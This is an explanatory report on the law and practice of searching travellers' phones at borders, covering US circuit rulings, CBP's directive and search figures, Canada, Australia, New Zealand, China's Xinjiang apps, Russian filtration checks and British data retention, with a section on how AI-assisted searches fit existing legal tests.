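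A phone is property, but searching it can reveal more about a person than a strip search. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. Police may search the person's pockets without a warrant to find weapons and prevent the destruction of evidence. The Court concluded that these reasons don't apply to a phone's data, because data can't injure an officer and a suspect can't delete it once police have taken the phone. It also relied on how much a phone reveals about its owner. The Court added that other exceptions might still justify searching a particular phone without a warrant, and judges have since disagreed about whether the border is one of them.

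### What CBP's directive allows

CBP's January 2026 directive, which replaced one from January 2018, covers any device that may contain electronic information. Its examples include flash drives, SIM cards, GPS units, drones, car infotainment systems and smartwatches, which the 2018 definition didn't name, according to BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US*. The change probably gave officers little new power, because the 2018 directive already covered "any other communication, electronic, or digital devices".

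A change to the definition of an advanced search may matter more. Under the 2018 definition, a search was advanced if an officer connected external equipment "to review, copy, and/or analyze" the contents, as quoted in *Anibowei v. Blanche* (2026), a petition to the Supreme Court. The 2026 definition drops "review", so connecting equipment only to read the contents is arguably no longer an advanced search. The petition calls the two versions "substantially similar", which seems too generous to CBP on this point.

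In urgent cases, officers may carry out an advanced search over a national security concern and notify the senior official afterwards. Allowing such a concern to replace reasonable suspicion is hard to reconcile with the law where courts require suspicion, because the concern need not involve any suspicion of the traveller. CBP acknowledges that binding court rulings can add requirements, and tells officers to follow the policy for the place where the search began.

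Officers must keep the phone offline during the search, but they may read an email that it has already downloaded.

Officers can also send the phone, or a copy of its data, to someone else for help. They need no suspicion to ask for a translation or help with encryption, but they need reasonable suspicion to ask an expert about the "meaning, context, or value" of what they found. CBP therefore distinguishes between making a message readable and working out what it implies, although an LLM can do both in a single answer.

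### How often CBP searches devices

CBP's figures show a steep rise since 2012:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Device searches |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,085 |
| 2015 | 8,503 |
| 2018 | 33,296 |
| 2023 | 41,767 |
| 2024 | 47,047 |
| 2025 | 55,318 |
| 2026, first nine months | 52,081 |

The figures for 2012 and 2025 come from the Anibowei petition, those for 2015 and 2018 from *Phone Searches at the US Border Hit a Record High*, and those for 2023 and 2024 from Oliver's *U.S. border agents searching electronic devices is way up* (2026). CBP sometimes revises its counts, so other sources differ slightly. For instance, the quarterly figures Laperruque collected for 2025 add up to 55,424.

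CBP almost certainly carried out a record number of searches in fiscal 2026. It had not published a figure for the last quarter by 8 November, according to *美國邊境電子裝置搜查的件數與出國前的判斷* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. But 3,238 searches in that quarter would be enough to pass the 2025 total, and CBP has carried out at least 10,000 in every quarter since the start of 2023.

Most of the growth is in searches by hand. Forensic searches nearly doubled, from 2,285 in 2012 to 4,396 in 2025, while all other searches rose from 2,800 to 50,922. The comparison is rough because CBP's definitions have changed. Still, the courts' disagreement over forensic searches directly affects only about 8% of the 2025 total.

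Any one traveller is unlikely to have a device searched. CBP searched about one device for every 7,600 people it processed in 2025. If all of those searches took place in secondary inspection, it searched roughly one for every 230 people sent there. About 78% of the people whose devices were searched in fiscal 2024 were not US citizens, according to CP24's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025).

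### Where the appeals courts stand

The federal appeals courts, called circuits, each cover a group of states. Their rulings on phones mostly begin with *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), a Ninth Circuit case about a laptop. The judges compared a forensic search to reading a diary line by line and also seeing everything the writer had erased. They required reasonable suspicion for a forensic search but allowed a quick look by hand without it.

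The Fourth Circuit similarly held in *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018) that a forensic search requires some suspicion of the individual, but it didn't decide how much. The month-long examination of the phone in that case had produced an 896-page report. A year later, in *United States v. Aigbekaen*, the court added that the suspected offence must be connected to the purposes of a border search, such as blocking contraband or protecting national security.

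The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Touset* (2018), holding that officers need no suspicion even for a forensic search of a phone, because a phone is property.

In *United States v. Mendez* (2024), the Seventh Circuit didn't have to choose between these views. An officer at O'Hare airport in Chicago had scrolled through Marcos Mendez's photos and found child abuse images. By the time officers copied the phone's photos and videos, they had enough suspicion to satisfy any court. The case shows how a search by hand can supply the grounds for a forensic one. A rule requiring suspicion for forensic searches therefore mainly protects travellers whose phones show nothing suspicious when searched by hand.

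In 2026, two appeals courts ruled for the first time on phone searches done by hand. In *United States v. Belmonte Cardozo* (2026), a CBP officer at Washington Dulles airport opened the photo galleries of two iPhones, including the hidden ones, and found child abuse images within about two minutes. The Fourth Circuit held on 13 July that such a search is routine. The Second Circuit decided *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026) on 17 September. Officers at JFK airport in New York had twice scrolled through Chinwendu Alisigwe's phone and photographed evidence of bank fraud.

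| Circuit | Main rulings | Search by hand | Forensic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Boston) | *Alasaad* (2021) | No suspicion | No warrant; need for suspicion unsettled |
| Second (New York) | *Alisigwe* (2026) | No suspicion | Not at issue, but the court's reasoning would require no suspicion |
| Fourth (Virginia, Maryland) | *Kolsuz* (2018), *Belmonte Cardozo* (2026) | No suspicion | Suspicion of an offence connected to the border; level undecided |
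| Fifth (Texas) | *Castillo* and *Malik* (2023) | No suspicion | Reasonable suspicion at most |
| Seventh (Chicago) | *Mendez* (2024) | No suspicion | No warrant; need for suspicion undecided |
| Ninth (California) | *Cotterman* (2013), *Cano* (2019) | No suspicion | Reasonable suspicion that the device holds digital contraband |
| Eleventh (Florida, Georgia) | *Touset* (2018) | No suspicion | No suspicion |

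The Fourth and Ninth Circuits require only suspicion when a search serves the purposes of the border exception. When officers are looking for something else, the exception doesn't apply and they need a warrant. This is why summaries of these cases can seem to contradict each other. The Anibowei petition counts these two circuits as sometimes requiring a warrant, while the judges in *Mendez* wrote that no circuit had read *Riley* to require more than reasonable suspicion for even the most intrusive search of a device at the border. The petition counts six circuits that never require a warrant, and *Alisigwe*, decided a month after the petition, makes seven.

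The petition also argues that a traveller's rights depend on which part of the border they cross. In a criminal case, those rights can instead depend on where the trial takes place. *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant* (Sati and Peck, 2026) describes *United States v. Eta*, in which officers looked through three phones at Atlanta's airport. Atlanta is in the Eleventh Circuit, but the Seventh Circuit heard the appeal and applied *Mendez*. The choice of circuit made no difference there because both courts allow searches by hand without suspicion, but it could decide a case involving a forensic search.

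### Do phone searches serve the purposes of the border?

The main disagreement is over whether the reasons for searching suitcases also apply to phones. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in Reason that they don't, because nobody can hide a person in a phone and data isn't subject to tariffs. Kerr accepts that the government has an interest in keeping out child abuse images, but says officers search phones to catch criminals, and that the border gives them an opportunity they wouldn't otherwise have. He would require a warrant, at least for American citizens.

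The Anibowei petition adds that a smuggler can leave illegal files in an online account, cross with an empty phone and download them afterwards. The judges in *Mendez* and *Belmonte Cardozo* replied that the government may still stop the copy on the phone. The facts of those cases support them, because both men carried illegal images through an airport. Kerr's description of the government's motive is therefore too broad, although it fits *Alisigwe* and *Eta*, where investigators were looking into fraud.

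The majority in *Alisigwe* gave a broader answer, reasoning that because the government controls which people and goods enter the country, looking for evidence of crime among arriving travellers is part of border control. The judges relied on an earlier ruling that a border search is valid even if officers conduct it for an ordinary criminal investigation. On this view, hardly any search of an arriving traveller's phone could fall outside the exception.

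One of the petition's better arguments is historical. In *United States v. Ramsey* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed customs officers to open international mail to look for contraband, but regulations barred them from reading the letters without a warrant. The Court did not decide whether they could do so if the regulations changed. An officer who scrolls through messages is reading correspondence, so *Ramsey* does not seem to settle the matter in the government's favour.

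Some trial judges have required a warrant. In *United States v. Smith* (2023), officers at Newark airport made Jatiek Smith hand over his phone and password, looked through the phone and saved a copy. Judge Jed Rakoff held that officers generally need a warrant to copy and search an American citizen's phone, but he did not exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Sultanov* (2024), Judge Nina Morrison held that even a search by hand generally requires a warrant. Both judges sit in New York, where *Alisigwe* has since overridden their view of searches by hand.

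Smith's appeal was still pending in August 2026. It could force the Second Circuit to address copying, which *Alisigwe* didn't involve. In a brief supporting Smith, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the court should require reasonable suspicion if it wouldn't require a warrant. Judge Lee agreed with the result in *Alisigwe* but argued in a separate opinion that officers should need some suspicion, according to the anoni.net article.

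A rule requiring suspicion would probably not have helped the defendants in the leading cases. The trial judges in *Mendez*, *Belmonte Cardozo* and *Alisigwe* all found that officers had reasonable suspicion, and Eta was under investigation too. The appeals courts therefore made the rule for travellers nobody suspects in cases about people whom officers had good reason to search. Travellers who are searched without suspicion and have nothing illegal on their phones rarely reach an appeals court, because there is no prosecution to appeal.

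Even if a defendant shows that a phone search was unlawful, prosecutors may still use the evidence under the good-faith exception if officers reasonably relied on the law at the time. The Fourth Circuit used this exception in *Kolsuz*, and noted in *Belmonte Cardozo* that it would have applied it there too.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Second Circuit Allows Government to Search Electronic Devices at the Border* (2026) raises a separate free speech objection. It argues that the First Amendment should require a warrant because phones hold people's private thoughts and associations. The majority in *Alisigwe* answered that such a rule would protect phones but not paper diaries. That is a fair point about consistency, but a phone can hold years of private writing that few travellers would carry on paper. Reason's *Border agents seized and copied an immigration policy critic's phone*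 (2026) describes the kind of case that worries the institute.

### Cases that could change the rules

George Anibowei is an immigration lawyer in Texas and a naturalised citizen. Border agents have searched his phone at least five times and copied all of its data in 2016. In his petition (No. 26-208), he asks the Supreme Court whether officers may search a phone's contents at the border without a warrant. Because he wants the courts to strike down the CBP and ICE directives, the good-faith exception can't block his claim. In 2021, the government itself told the Court that the circuits were in "entrenched" conflict on the issue.

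The petition has weaknesses as a test case. It challenges CBP's 2018 directive, which CBP has since replaced, and the Supreme Court denied an earlier petition from Anibowei in January 2024, when the case was at a preliminary stage. As of early November 2026, the Court had never decided how the border exception applies to phones.

The petition also cites *Chatrie v. United States*, from June 2026, as the second case in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for location data held by a company. Anibowei's lawyers argue that data stored only on the traveller's own phone deserves at least as much protection. But neither location case arose at a border, which is the same reason appeals courts give for not following *Riley*.

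*Chavarria v. DHS*, filed in Washington in December 2025, also challenges the directives under the Fourth Amendment, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*. The Anibowei petition cites the complaint's example of a school administrator whose phone may hold confidential student records.

Prosecutors in Atlanta accuse an American citizen of making his phone erase its data when agents asked for the password in January 2025. They are relying on a rarely used law against destroying property to prevent its seizure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (2026). If the accused man argues that the search was unlawful, he will do so in the circuit that gives officers the most freedom. Simply refusing to give a password is a different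 matter, and the judges in *Belmonte Cardozo* declined to address whether forcing someone to reveal a passcode breaches the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination.

### Would an AI search count as manual or forensic?

No court is known to have ruled on the use of AI in a border phone search, so any answer has to come from the reasons judges gave in other cases. The fullest set is in *Belmonte Cardozo*, where the Fourth Circuit listed four differences between manual and forensic searches. Three ways of searching without a forensic extraction put those differences under strain:

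| The court's description of a manual search | Keyword search in an app | AI search built into the phone | AI run on photographs of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the looking | Software finds the matches and the officer reads them | A model chooses what the officer sees | The officer scrolls and a model reads |
| It ends when the officer's time and attention run out | It checks every indexed message in the app | It may check much of the phone in seconds | It checks everything the officer scrolls past |
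| It shows only what a user can see | Still true | Mostly still true | Still true |
| It leaves only memory and notes | Still true | Still true, unless the officer records the answers | No longer true, because the photographs are a partial copy |

A court may soon consider keyword searches. In an appeal by Michael Inofuentes, civil liberties groups say that CBP agents ran keyword searches of WhatsApp messages during a long search by hand. The messages included medical records and correspondence with a lawyer, according to NACDL's *United States v. Michael Inofuentes* (2026). The groups filed their brief in June. After *Belmonte Cardozo*, decided a month later, they can no longer expect the Fourth Circuit to treat every search by hand as nonroutine, but they can still argue that this one went too far.

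Belmonte Cardozo argued that a manual search is about as intrusive as a forensic one because an iPhone can find saved pictures from a typed word, or all the pictures of a particular person. The judges ruled against him without discussing those features in detail. The officer had opened the photo galleries, so the judges didn't have to decide what would follow if she had used the search features to find the pictures.

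The government's best argument is that using a phone includes using its built-in search. The Fourth Circuit described a manual search as one in which the officer "reads what any user would see", and any user can type into a search box. A rule based on whether officers connected equipment is also easy to apply at a busy airport. If the rule depended on how much the software did, an officer might need a lawyer's advice before using a feature on the traveller's own phone.

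But the Fourth Circuit judges relied heavily on human limits, writing that border officials lack the time and staff to find by hand what a forensic search would recover. The judges in *Mendez* similarly reasoned that an officer who has to scroll is less likely to reach a phone's "revealing nooks and crannies". An AI search removes much of that protection, even if nobody plugs in a cable. A traveller could fairly argue that such a search is nonroutine under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, although a phone's built-in search usually can't recover deleted files or hidden system logs.

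The Fourth Circuit left room for limits on manual searches, warning that a search might be unreasonable if it deprives someone of their phone for an extended period. An AI search could avoid that problem by being quick. To limit such a search, a court would have to rely instead on the older principle, also quoted in the opinion, that a search can become unlawful through its "intolerable intensity and scope".

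Photographing or filming a screen raises a different problem, because an officer can record far more than they could read during the search. If an officer filmed a chat while scrolling through two screens a second, with ten messages on each, half an hour of video would capture 36,000 messages. Reading at two seconds per message, the officer would get through only 900 in that time. A model could transcribe the video and search it long after the traveller had left. CBP has said it wants AI to analyse extracted data, but it isn't known to use AI on pictures of screens.

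In *Alisigwe*, the Second Circuit allowed officers to photograph what they found, but the opinion concerned evidence they had seen for themselves. Filming everything on the phone to read later is much closer to making a forensic copy. The Fourth Circuit objected to forensic copies because the government can keep them, study them at leisure and search them for keywords, and it could do the same with a video.

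The definition of an advanced search in CBP's directive fits these methods poorly because it depends on connecting equipment to the phone. Neither the phone's own AI search nor a camera pointed at the screen involves such a connection, so using either would apparently count as a basic search, which requires no suspicion. The rule about keeping the phone offline would block AI features that depend on remote servers, but not those that run on the phone. In a basic search, officers may document only information related to immigration, customs or other law enforcement, which should rule out filming a whole chat history just in case.

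Translation could create the largest loophole. A search counts as advanced if officers connect equipment to a phone to analyse its contents, but not if they connect it only to translate them. If the translation program is an LLM, an officer could ask it to translate a conversation and mention anything suspicious. The second request is analysis, as the word is ordinarily read, and should require suspicion or a national security concern. A supervisor could tell whether an officer had asked for more than a translation only by seeing what the officer had typed.

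AI could also weaken the suspicion rule for forensic searches. In *Mendez*, the officer had seen illegal images before anyone copied the phone. With AI, an officer may instead rely on a message flagged by a built-in search or a translated summary to justify an advanced search. Most flags for rare material are false alarms, so a flag that no officer has checked against the original message would be a weak basis for suspicion.

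The Ninth Circuit's approach may work better as the technology changes, because it also limits what officers may look for. Under *Cano*, the border exception covers only a search for contraband, whatever the method. Asking a phone's AI to find child abuse images could fit that limit, but asking it whom the traveller met abroad would not. The test depends on what the officer asked, which a court can examine if the phone or the agency kept a record.

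In the Second and Eleventh Circuits, the distinction hardly matters. Their judges reason that a phone is property, which officers can search at the border without suspicion. On that reasoning, an officer could use any AI tool on any traveller's phone, and the main restraint would be CBP's own definition of an advanced search.

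## What powers do other countries use at borders and checkpoints?

Canada, Australia and New Zealand started from the same idea as the American border exception, that officers may inspect anything a traveller brings in, including a phone. Courts in two Canadian provinces have since held that the power to search phones must have some limit, and New Zealand's parliament has written a suspicion requirement into its customs law. Neither change has happened in Australia. China and Russia also inspect phones under security powers that have little to do with customs. Much of the evidence about China comes from software that outsiders reverse-engineered, and much of that about Russia comes from court papers and wartime testimony.

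### Canada's courts and Parliament

Canada's Customs Act lets border officers examine any imported goods, and its definition of goods includes "any document in any form". The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) treats phone files as documents, so its officers need no grounds under the Act to search a phone. Most courts accepted this for years, relying on *R. v. Simmons* (1988), in which the Supreme Court of Canada treated baggage checks as far less intrusive than strip searches.

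In *R. v. Canfield* (2020), the Alberta Court of Appeal held that a phone search can be a significant intrusion, though a lesser one than a strip search, and that a law with no limits on such searches breaches the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The court left the choice of limit to Parliament but suggested that a standard lower than reasonable suspicion might be enough. It suspended its ruling for a year to give Parliament time to act (Valiquet, Chesoi and Forget, 2024, *Legislative Summary of Bill S-7*).

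The government responded in March 2022 with Bill S-7, which proposed a lower threshold called "reasonable general concern". The Senate replaced this with "reasonable grounds to suspect" and required officers to disconnect the phone from its networks before searching it. The bill would also have set rules for the American officers who clear US-bound passengers inside Canada. It stalled in the House of Commons and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Customs Act and the Preclearance Act, 2016*.

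By then the Ontario Court of Appeal had set a threshold for device searches in *R. v. Scott* (2024), better known as *Pike*. The case concerned two men who returned to Canada in 2020 with child abuse images on their devices. Under the Customs Act, officers could search a device as long as they were sincerely looking for evidence of a border violation. Chief Justice Tulloch wrote that sincerity "is just not enough" and required objective facts that establish a reasonable possibility of finding such evidence on the device.

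The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) accepted that this standard wouldn't jeopardise its work. Its policy already told officers to search only when they could point to such facts, although the policy doesn't have the force of law. But in 2022, when senators were considering Bill S-7, the agency had argued against applying a reasonable-suspicion rule nationally (CBSA, 2022).

Slaw's *Ontario Is the Second Appeal Court to Find a Search* (2024) points out that the reasonable-suspicion rule also guards against mass surveillance, because officers can't reasonably suspect everyone who arrives from a particular place. The rule therefore makes it harder to copy the phones of everyone on a flight and use the data to map a community.

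The ruling did not free either man. The court admitted the evidence because the officers had relied in good faith on the law at the time, and American courts take a similar approach. But it found that an officer had breached Pike's right to a lawyer by detaining him, asking for his passwords and searching his devices without telling him about that right.

The Ontario court suspended its ruling until February 2025. It is unclear whether the court later extended the suspension, or what CBSA has told its officers since. Parliament could still set a lower standard for some items, such as receipts and travel documents, but it isn't known to have set any standard for phones. According to Courthouse Libraries BC's *New Search Powers in Bill C-2 (the Strong Borders Act)*, the later Bill C-2 proposed new powers over goods awaiting export, but these would not cover devices that people carry as they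 leave. Parliament enacted a border statute on 26 March 2026 that includes rules on customs facilities (Justice Canada, 2026).

### Passcodes and copies in Canada

The Canada Border Services Agency's *Examining personal digital devices at the Canadian border* tells travellers that they must give their password when asked. The officer writes the password on a piece of paper and takes the phone offline. If the traveller refuses, the agency may detain or seize the phone.

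Refusing to give a password can also lead to prosecution. Alain Philippon refused to give the password to his BlackBerry at Halifax airport in 2015, and prosecutors charged him with hindering an officer. He pleaded guilty on the eve of his trial, so no court decided whether the law required him to disclose it (Roy, 2019, *Unstoppable Search Meets Immovable Expectation of Privacy*).

A lawyer named Wright also refused, and officers told him they would send his devices to a government laboratory to try to crack the passwords. He sued, and in National Magazine's *Canada's border is not a Charter-free zone*, he alleges that the main purpose of the searches is to download travellers' contacts for a database that CBSA shares with police and intelligence agencies. This is one litigant's claim, and CBSA's licences from Magnet Forensics show only that it buys forensic software, not that it runs such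 a database.

Canada's Bill S-7 would have given border officers an express power to make electronic copies, according to the Canada Border Services Agency's (CBSA) *Other issues* (2022). This suggests that their present authority to copy a phone is less clear. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2019) investigated six travellers' complaints and concluded that CBSA had broken the Privacy Act. The Office also took the view that remotely stored data isn't "goods", so the customs power doesn't cover it.

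### What happened to Canada's search numbers

Canada publishes how many travellers have their devices examined and how often officers then find a customs or immigration violation. The United States doesn't publish these two figures together. Between November 2017 and June 2025, Canadian officers examined the devices of 37,378 travellers and found a violation in 14,240 cases, or 38%, according to the law firm Strategic Criminal Defence.

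The total hides a steep fall. Adding up CBSA's monthly counts gives these figures:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers processed | 96.9 million | 86.0 million |
| Travellers whose devices officers examined | 14,313 | 1,114 |
| Rate | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 77,000 |
| Examinations that found a violation | 5,380 (38%) | 492 (44%) |

Canada searched travellers' devices at a slightly higher rate in 2018 than the United States did in 2025. By 2023, Canada's rate had fallen to about a tenth of the 2025 US rate.

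CBSA links the drop in 2020 to the pandemic, when far fewer people travelled. But searches had already fallen in 2019, to 11,057 travellers' devices, although traffic was about level, and they didn't recover when traffic did after the pandemic. The court rulings came too late to have started the decline, but they are a plausible reason the numbers stayed low, since Ontario has the country's busiest airport. Valiquet and colleagues suggest another explanation, that many officers may not complete the paperwork CBSA uses to compile its figures.

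The share of searches that found something rose by only six percentage points, so the searches officers gave up had apparently been almost as productive as the ones they kept. This is the best evidence in the published figures that fewer searches can mean more missed violations. The resulting harm is harder to judge, because an undervalued handbag and a collection of child abuse images each count as one violation, and officers may have caught some of the handbags by other means.

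The Canadian figures also provide a real base rate for the earlier calculation about false alarms. If 38% of searched phones contained what a tool was designed to detect, and the tool flagged 95% of those phones and 2% of the rest, about 97% of its flags would be correct. But the 38% covers all kinds of violations, and no tool detects every kind at once. The base rate for any single kind must be lower.

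### Australia

Australian customs law also treats a phone as goods, and the Customs Act 1901 lets officers examine goods without suspecting anyone. Before copying a document, an officer must be satisfied that it may contain relevant information, such as information about prohibited imports. No Australian ruling comparable to *Canfield* or *Pike* is known.

The Australian Border Force searched devices at least 41,410 times between 2017 and 2021, according to freedom of information figures reported in iTnews' *Border Force searched more than 40,000 devices in five years*. The true number is probably higher because the count leaves out travellers who refused to give their passcode. Only 951 of the searches are known to have involved phones, all after May 2020, when the agency began to record device types. The figures don't include the share of searches that found anything.

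*Searches* (barnoldlaw, 2022) reports that, according to released documents, travellers in Australia have "no legal obligation" to provide a phone passcode. However, officers don't have to tell them so, and may hold the phone of a traveller who refuses. The right therefore mostly helps people who have read about it beforehand, and a foreign visitor may not want to refuse while an officer is deciding whether to let them in.

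Australian Border Force officers also search devices for other agencies and share copies with them. The force's head, Michael Outram, defended this arrangement after a man complained that officers had taken his phone, according to iTnews' *Border Force defends temporary phone seizures at checkpoints*. The arrangement could let police see the contents of a phone they would need a warrant to search in the owner's home. In Canada, by contrast, CBSA guidelines forbid searching a device solely or primarily to find evidence of a crime.

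The Australian Border Force mostly justifies its searches by the child abuse cases they uncover. Its *More than one a day* reports that officers stopped more than 435 potential child sex offenders at airports in 2024 and 2025. One man arrested in Brisbane after a phone search held a permit to work with children. These are serious results, but nobody can calculate how often a search produces one without the number of devices searched in those years.

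### New Zealand

Since 1 October 2018, New Zealand's Customs and Excise Act 2018 has set two thresholds for searching devices. An officer needs reasonable cause to suspect relevant offending for an initial search. A full search, which can involve copying the data and examining it forensically, requires reasonable cause to *believe* that the device holds evidence of the offending. Belief is a higher standard than suspicion because it requires something closer to a probability than a reasonable possibility.

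The U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) directive also has two levels of search, but the lower level requires no suspicion. In New Zealand, an officer needs at least reasonable suspicion even to scroll through a phone. An AI search that ran on the phone without copying anything would therefore need the same suspicion in New Zealand, but might need none in the United States.

New Zealand customs officers can demand passwords and other help to open a device, and travellers who refuse can be fined NZ$5,000, according to TechSpot's *New Zealand customs officials can now demand travelers*. The passcode duty is narrower than Britain's under Schedule 7 because the New Zealand officer must first have grounds to suspect an offence.

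New Zealand Customs Service's *Electronic device examinations* reports 671 initial searches and 47 full searches in 2018–19, on devices belonging to 364 travellers. About 14.5 million people cross the border each year, so this was roughly one traveller in 40,000. Customs had examined 550 devices in 2017, according to *Would you rather give up your password or pay $5000*, a guide by the law firm Wynn Williams. So the new thresholds didn't cause a steep fall in searches like Canada's. Customs may already have been searching mostly people it suspected. If so, the law added a penalty for refusing but changed little about whom Customs searched.

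| | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for looking through a phone | None in the statute; *Pike* requires reasonable suspicion in Ontario | None | Reasonable suspicion |
| Grounds for copying | No separate express threshold | The document may hold relevant information | Reasonable belief |
| Refusing the passcode | CBSA may keep the phone; one traveller pleaded guilty to an offence | No legal duty to provide it, but officers may keep the phone | Fine of up to NZ$5,000 |
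| Published outcomes | Share of searches that found a violation | Selected cases | Number of searches only |
| AI known to analyse travellers' phones | None | None | None |

### China's state-security rules

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-espionage, issued two sets of rules on 26 April 2024 that took effect on 1 July. The rules let its officers collect text messages, emails, group chats, photographs, apps and log records, according to Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices*. One set covers criminal cases and the other covers administrative enforcement, where officers investigate suspected breaches of the law that may not be crimes.

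The administrative rules matter more to an ordinary traveller. Lu Chenyuan, a legal scholar, told Radio Free Asia that officers could stop people and search their devices without a warrant or a criminal investigation. Officers still need approval from a superior at municipal level or above, according to Chinascope's *Warrantless Phone Searches Allowed Under New Chinese National Security Regulations*. Britain and the United States also rely on senior officials to approve some phone searches. Such approval is a weak check if the official works for the same agency, and weaker if courts and journalists can't examine the decision afterwards.

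These rules apply nationwide and aren't border powers. Chinascope also reports, without giving evidence, that customs officers in Shenzhen and Shanghai had begun checking arriving travellers' phones at random. Customs is a separate agency from the ministry. Hong Kong has its own law. According to a forum post, *Refusing to hand over passwords can result in a one-year prison sentence* (2026), police there can demand a password if they have a magistrate's warrant, and refusal can mean a year in prison.

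### The app at the Xinjiang border

Much more is known about phone checks at Xinjiang's land border, because researchers obtained the software. Border officers made travellers hand over their unlocked phones and installed an Android app called BXAQ, or Fengcai. Several media organisations reported on the app in July 2019, after a traveller tipped off a German newspaper.

SBS reported that the app gathered every stored text message, along with call records, contacts, calendar entries and details of the phone. It also compared the phone's files with a list of more than 73,000 items, each identified by file size and digital fingerprint, with no name or description.

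In *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ”* (2019), the German security company Cure53 classed the app's collection of data and the transfer of that data from the phone as proven. The app packed the data into a single compressed file, uploaded it and left a log file on the phone. Cure53 was less sure about some details of the file matching and could not determine whether the app also contained a backdoor.

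Researchers at the Citizen Lab in Toronto identified about 1,400 of the listed files, or 2%, by matching their fingerprints with those of known files. The leaked Urumqi police database later revealed much more about the border list, because it names its files and the two overlap heavily. The overlap shows that the border list included Quran readings as well as violent propaganda.

Britain's border scan for child abuse images may well work in the same basic way as the Xinjiang app, but it looks for material that is illegal to possess, requires reasonable suspicion and gives the officer only an alert. The Xinjiang app searched for whatever the police had put on their list, which could include a recording of the Quran, and copied the traveller's messages and contacts even if nothing matched.

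### The police platform behind Xinjiang's checkpoints

Xinjiang's police also use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines records about residents and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app with technical help from Cure53 and published the results in 2019.

The platform used data from checkpoints inside the region, where the authorities recorded people's movements. Some checkpoints had machines known as "data doors", which collected identifying details from phones as their owners walked through. The phones didn't have to be unlocked, and their owners might not notice. The platform could use these details to track a phone from one checkpoint to the next without reading its messages.

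The officers' app also treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Having one on a phone could lead to further questions. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell from the code, the system relied heavily on simple rules, such as flagging a driver who wasn't the car's registered owner. These rules were enough to send officers to people's homes, though an LLM would be far more capable.

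It isn't established that the border app supplied data to this platform. Cure53 compared the two programs but classed its findings about their similarities as assumed rather than proven.

### Russian filtration checks

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its forces and their local allies put many Ukrainians leaving occupied areas through a screening process called filtration. Human Rights Watch documented officials taking fingerprints and photographs, searching belongings and phones, and questioning people about their political views. People who failed the screening risked detention, so refusing to give a passcode was hardly practical, regardless of the law.

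Court papers describe similar checks on Ukrainians who later tried to enter Russia. Meduza's *Russia has denied entry to multiple Ukrainians for deleting content* (2025) relays a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, which cited dozens of documents from appeals against entry bans. One woman had deleted her messages and entire photo gallery and hidden her YouTube history. A man had erased 5,000 photos and videos and several contacts. Meduza found another such case in public court records.

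Officers in these cases treated missing data as a reason for suspicion. UNN's *Russians have intensified the filtration*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russian officers may now treat the absence of pro-Ukrainian material as itself evidence. If so, a person who supports Ukraine can't pass by deleting messages, and someone who cleared their phone to protect a relative or free up storage looks just as guilty. The Ukrainians had deleted their data before they reached the border, whereas the man in Atlanta was accused of erasing his phone when agents asked for the password.

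The documented checks appear to have been manual. An officer can spot an empty gallery or a missing viewing history by scrolling, and the figure of 5,000 deleted files could have come from a "recently deleted" folder or the traveller's own answers. The court papers don't rule out a forensic tool, which could also have produced that figure.

Claims of more advanced methods come from Ukrainian sources with a stake in the war. *The Russians are installing spyware on the phones of Ukrainians*, published by the National Resistance Center, a Ukrainian government body, alleges that Russian forces secretly install software that can track a phone and read its files. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Pressures Civilians in Kherson to Install Russian Spy App “Max”* reports a resistance group's claim that soldiers at checkpoints on the road to Crimea make people install Max, a Russian messaging app. Either claim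 could be true, but neither account offers technical evidence. Researchers could test the spyware claim by examining an affected phone, as they did with the Xinjiang app.

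## Who checks the searches, and what happens to the copied data?

In Britain and the United States, travellers usually get their phones back within days, but officers may keep the copied data for years. Outside bodies have found poor records and doubtful deletion practices in both countries. None is known to have checked how accurately an AI tool analyses travellers' phones.

### Where British police keep the data

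According to Hall, police first store phone data taken under Schedule 7 in secure counter-terrorism systems, which he considers reasonably safe from outside hackers. They then pass data to local, regional and national bodies, such as the Border Threat Assessment Centre, each with its own systems and rules. Hall doesn't say how many people can search those systems.

Under police guidance, police should review such data every ten years and delete it unless they can justify keeping it. Hall is "entirely sceptical" that anyone can apply this rule consistently across so many systems. Deleting the original download wouldn't remove a contact list that an analyst had already copied into an intelligence report. AI would make it harder to delete every copy, because each summary or translation is another record to find and delete.

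The law sets no final date for deleting the data, because the question of whether a traveller has been involved in terrorism can stay open indefinitely. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, Lord Anderson, a former Independent Reviewer, proposed while Parliament was considering the bill that police should need reasonable grounds for suspicion to keep the data beyond three months. He called this generous to the police because the Supreme Court, which had suggested a similar rule in *Beghal*, seemed to have a period closer to seven days in mind.

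Anderson supported the new power over online accounts but objected to the test for keeping data from them in hostile-state cases. The bill required only that a constable believe keeping the data was necessary for national security or the country's economic well-being. Anderson wanted it to require that keeping the data actually be necessary, so that a court could check the decision against more than the constable's opinion.

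The minister, Lord Hanson, preferred to put safeguards in a code of practice. He also promised that the power over online accounts would not start until both Houses had approved the revised code, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). A traveller checking whether police can use the power yet should therefore look for an approved code as well as a start date. Parliament can normally only accept or reject a code like this, not amend it, so the time to argue for a retention limit is during the consultation.

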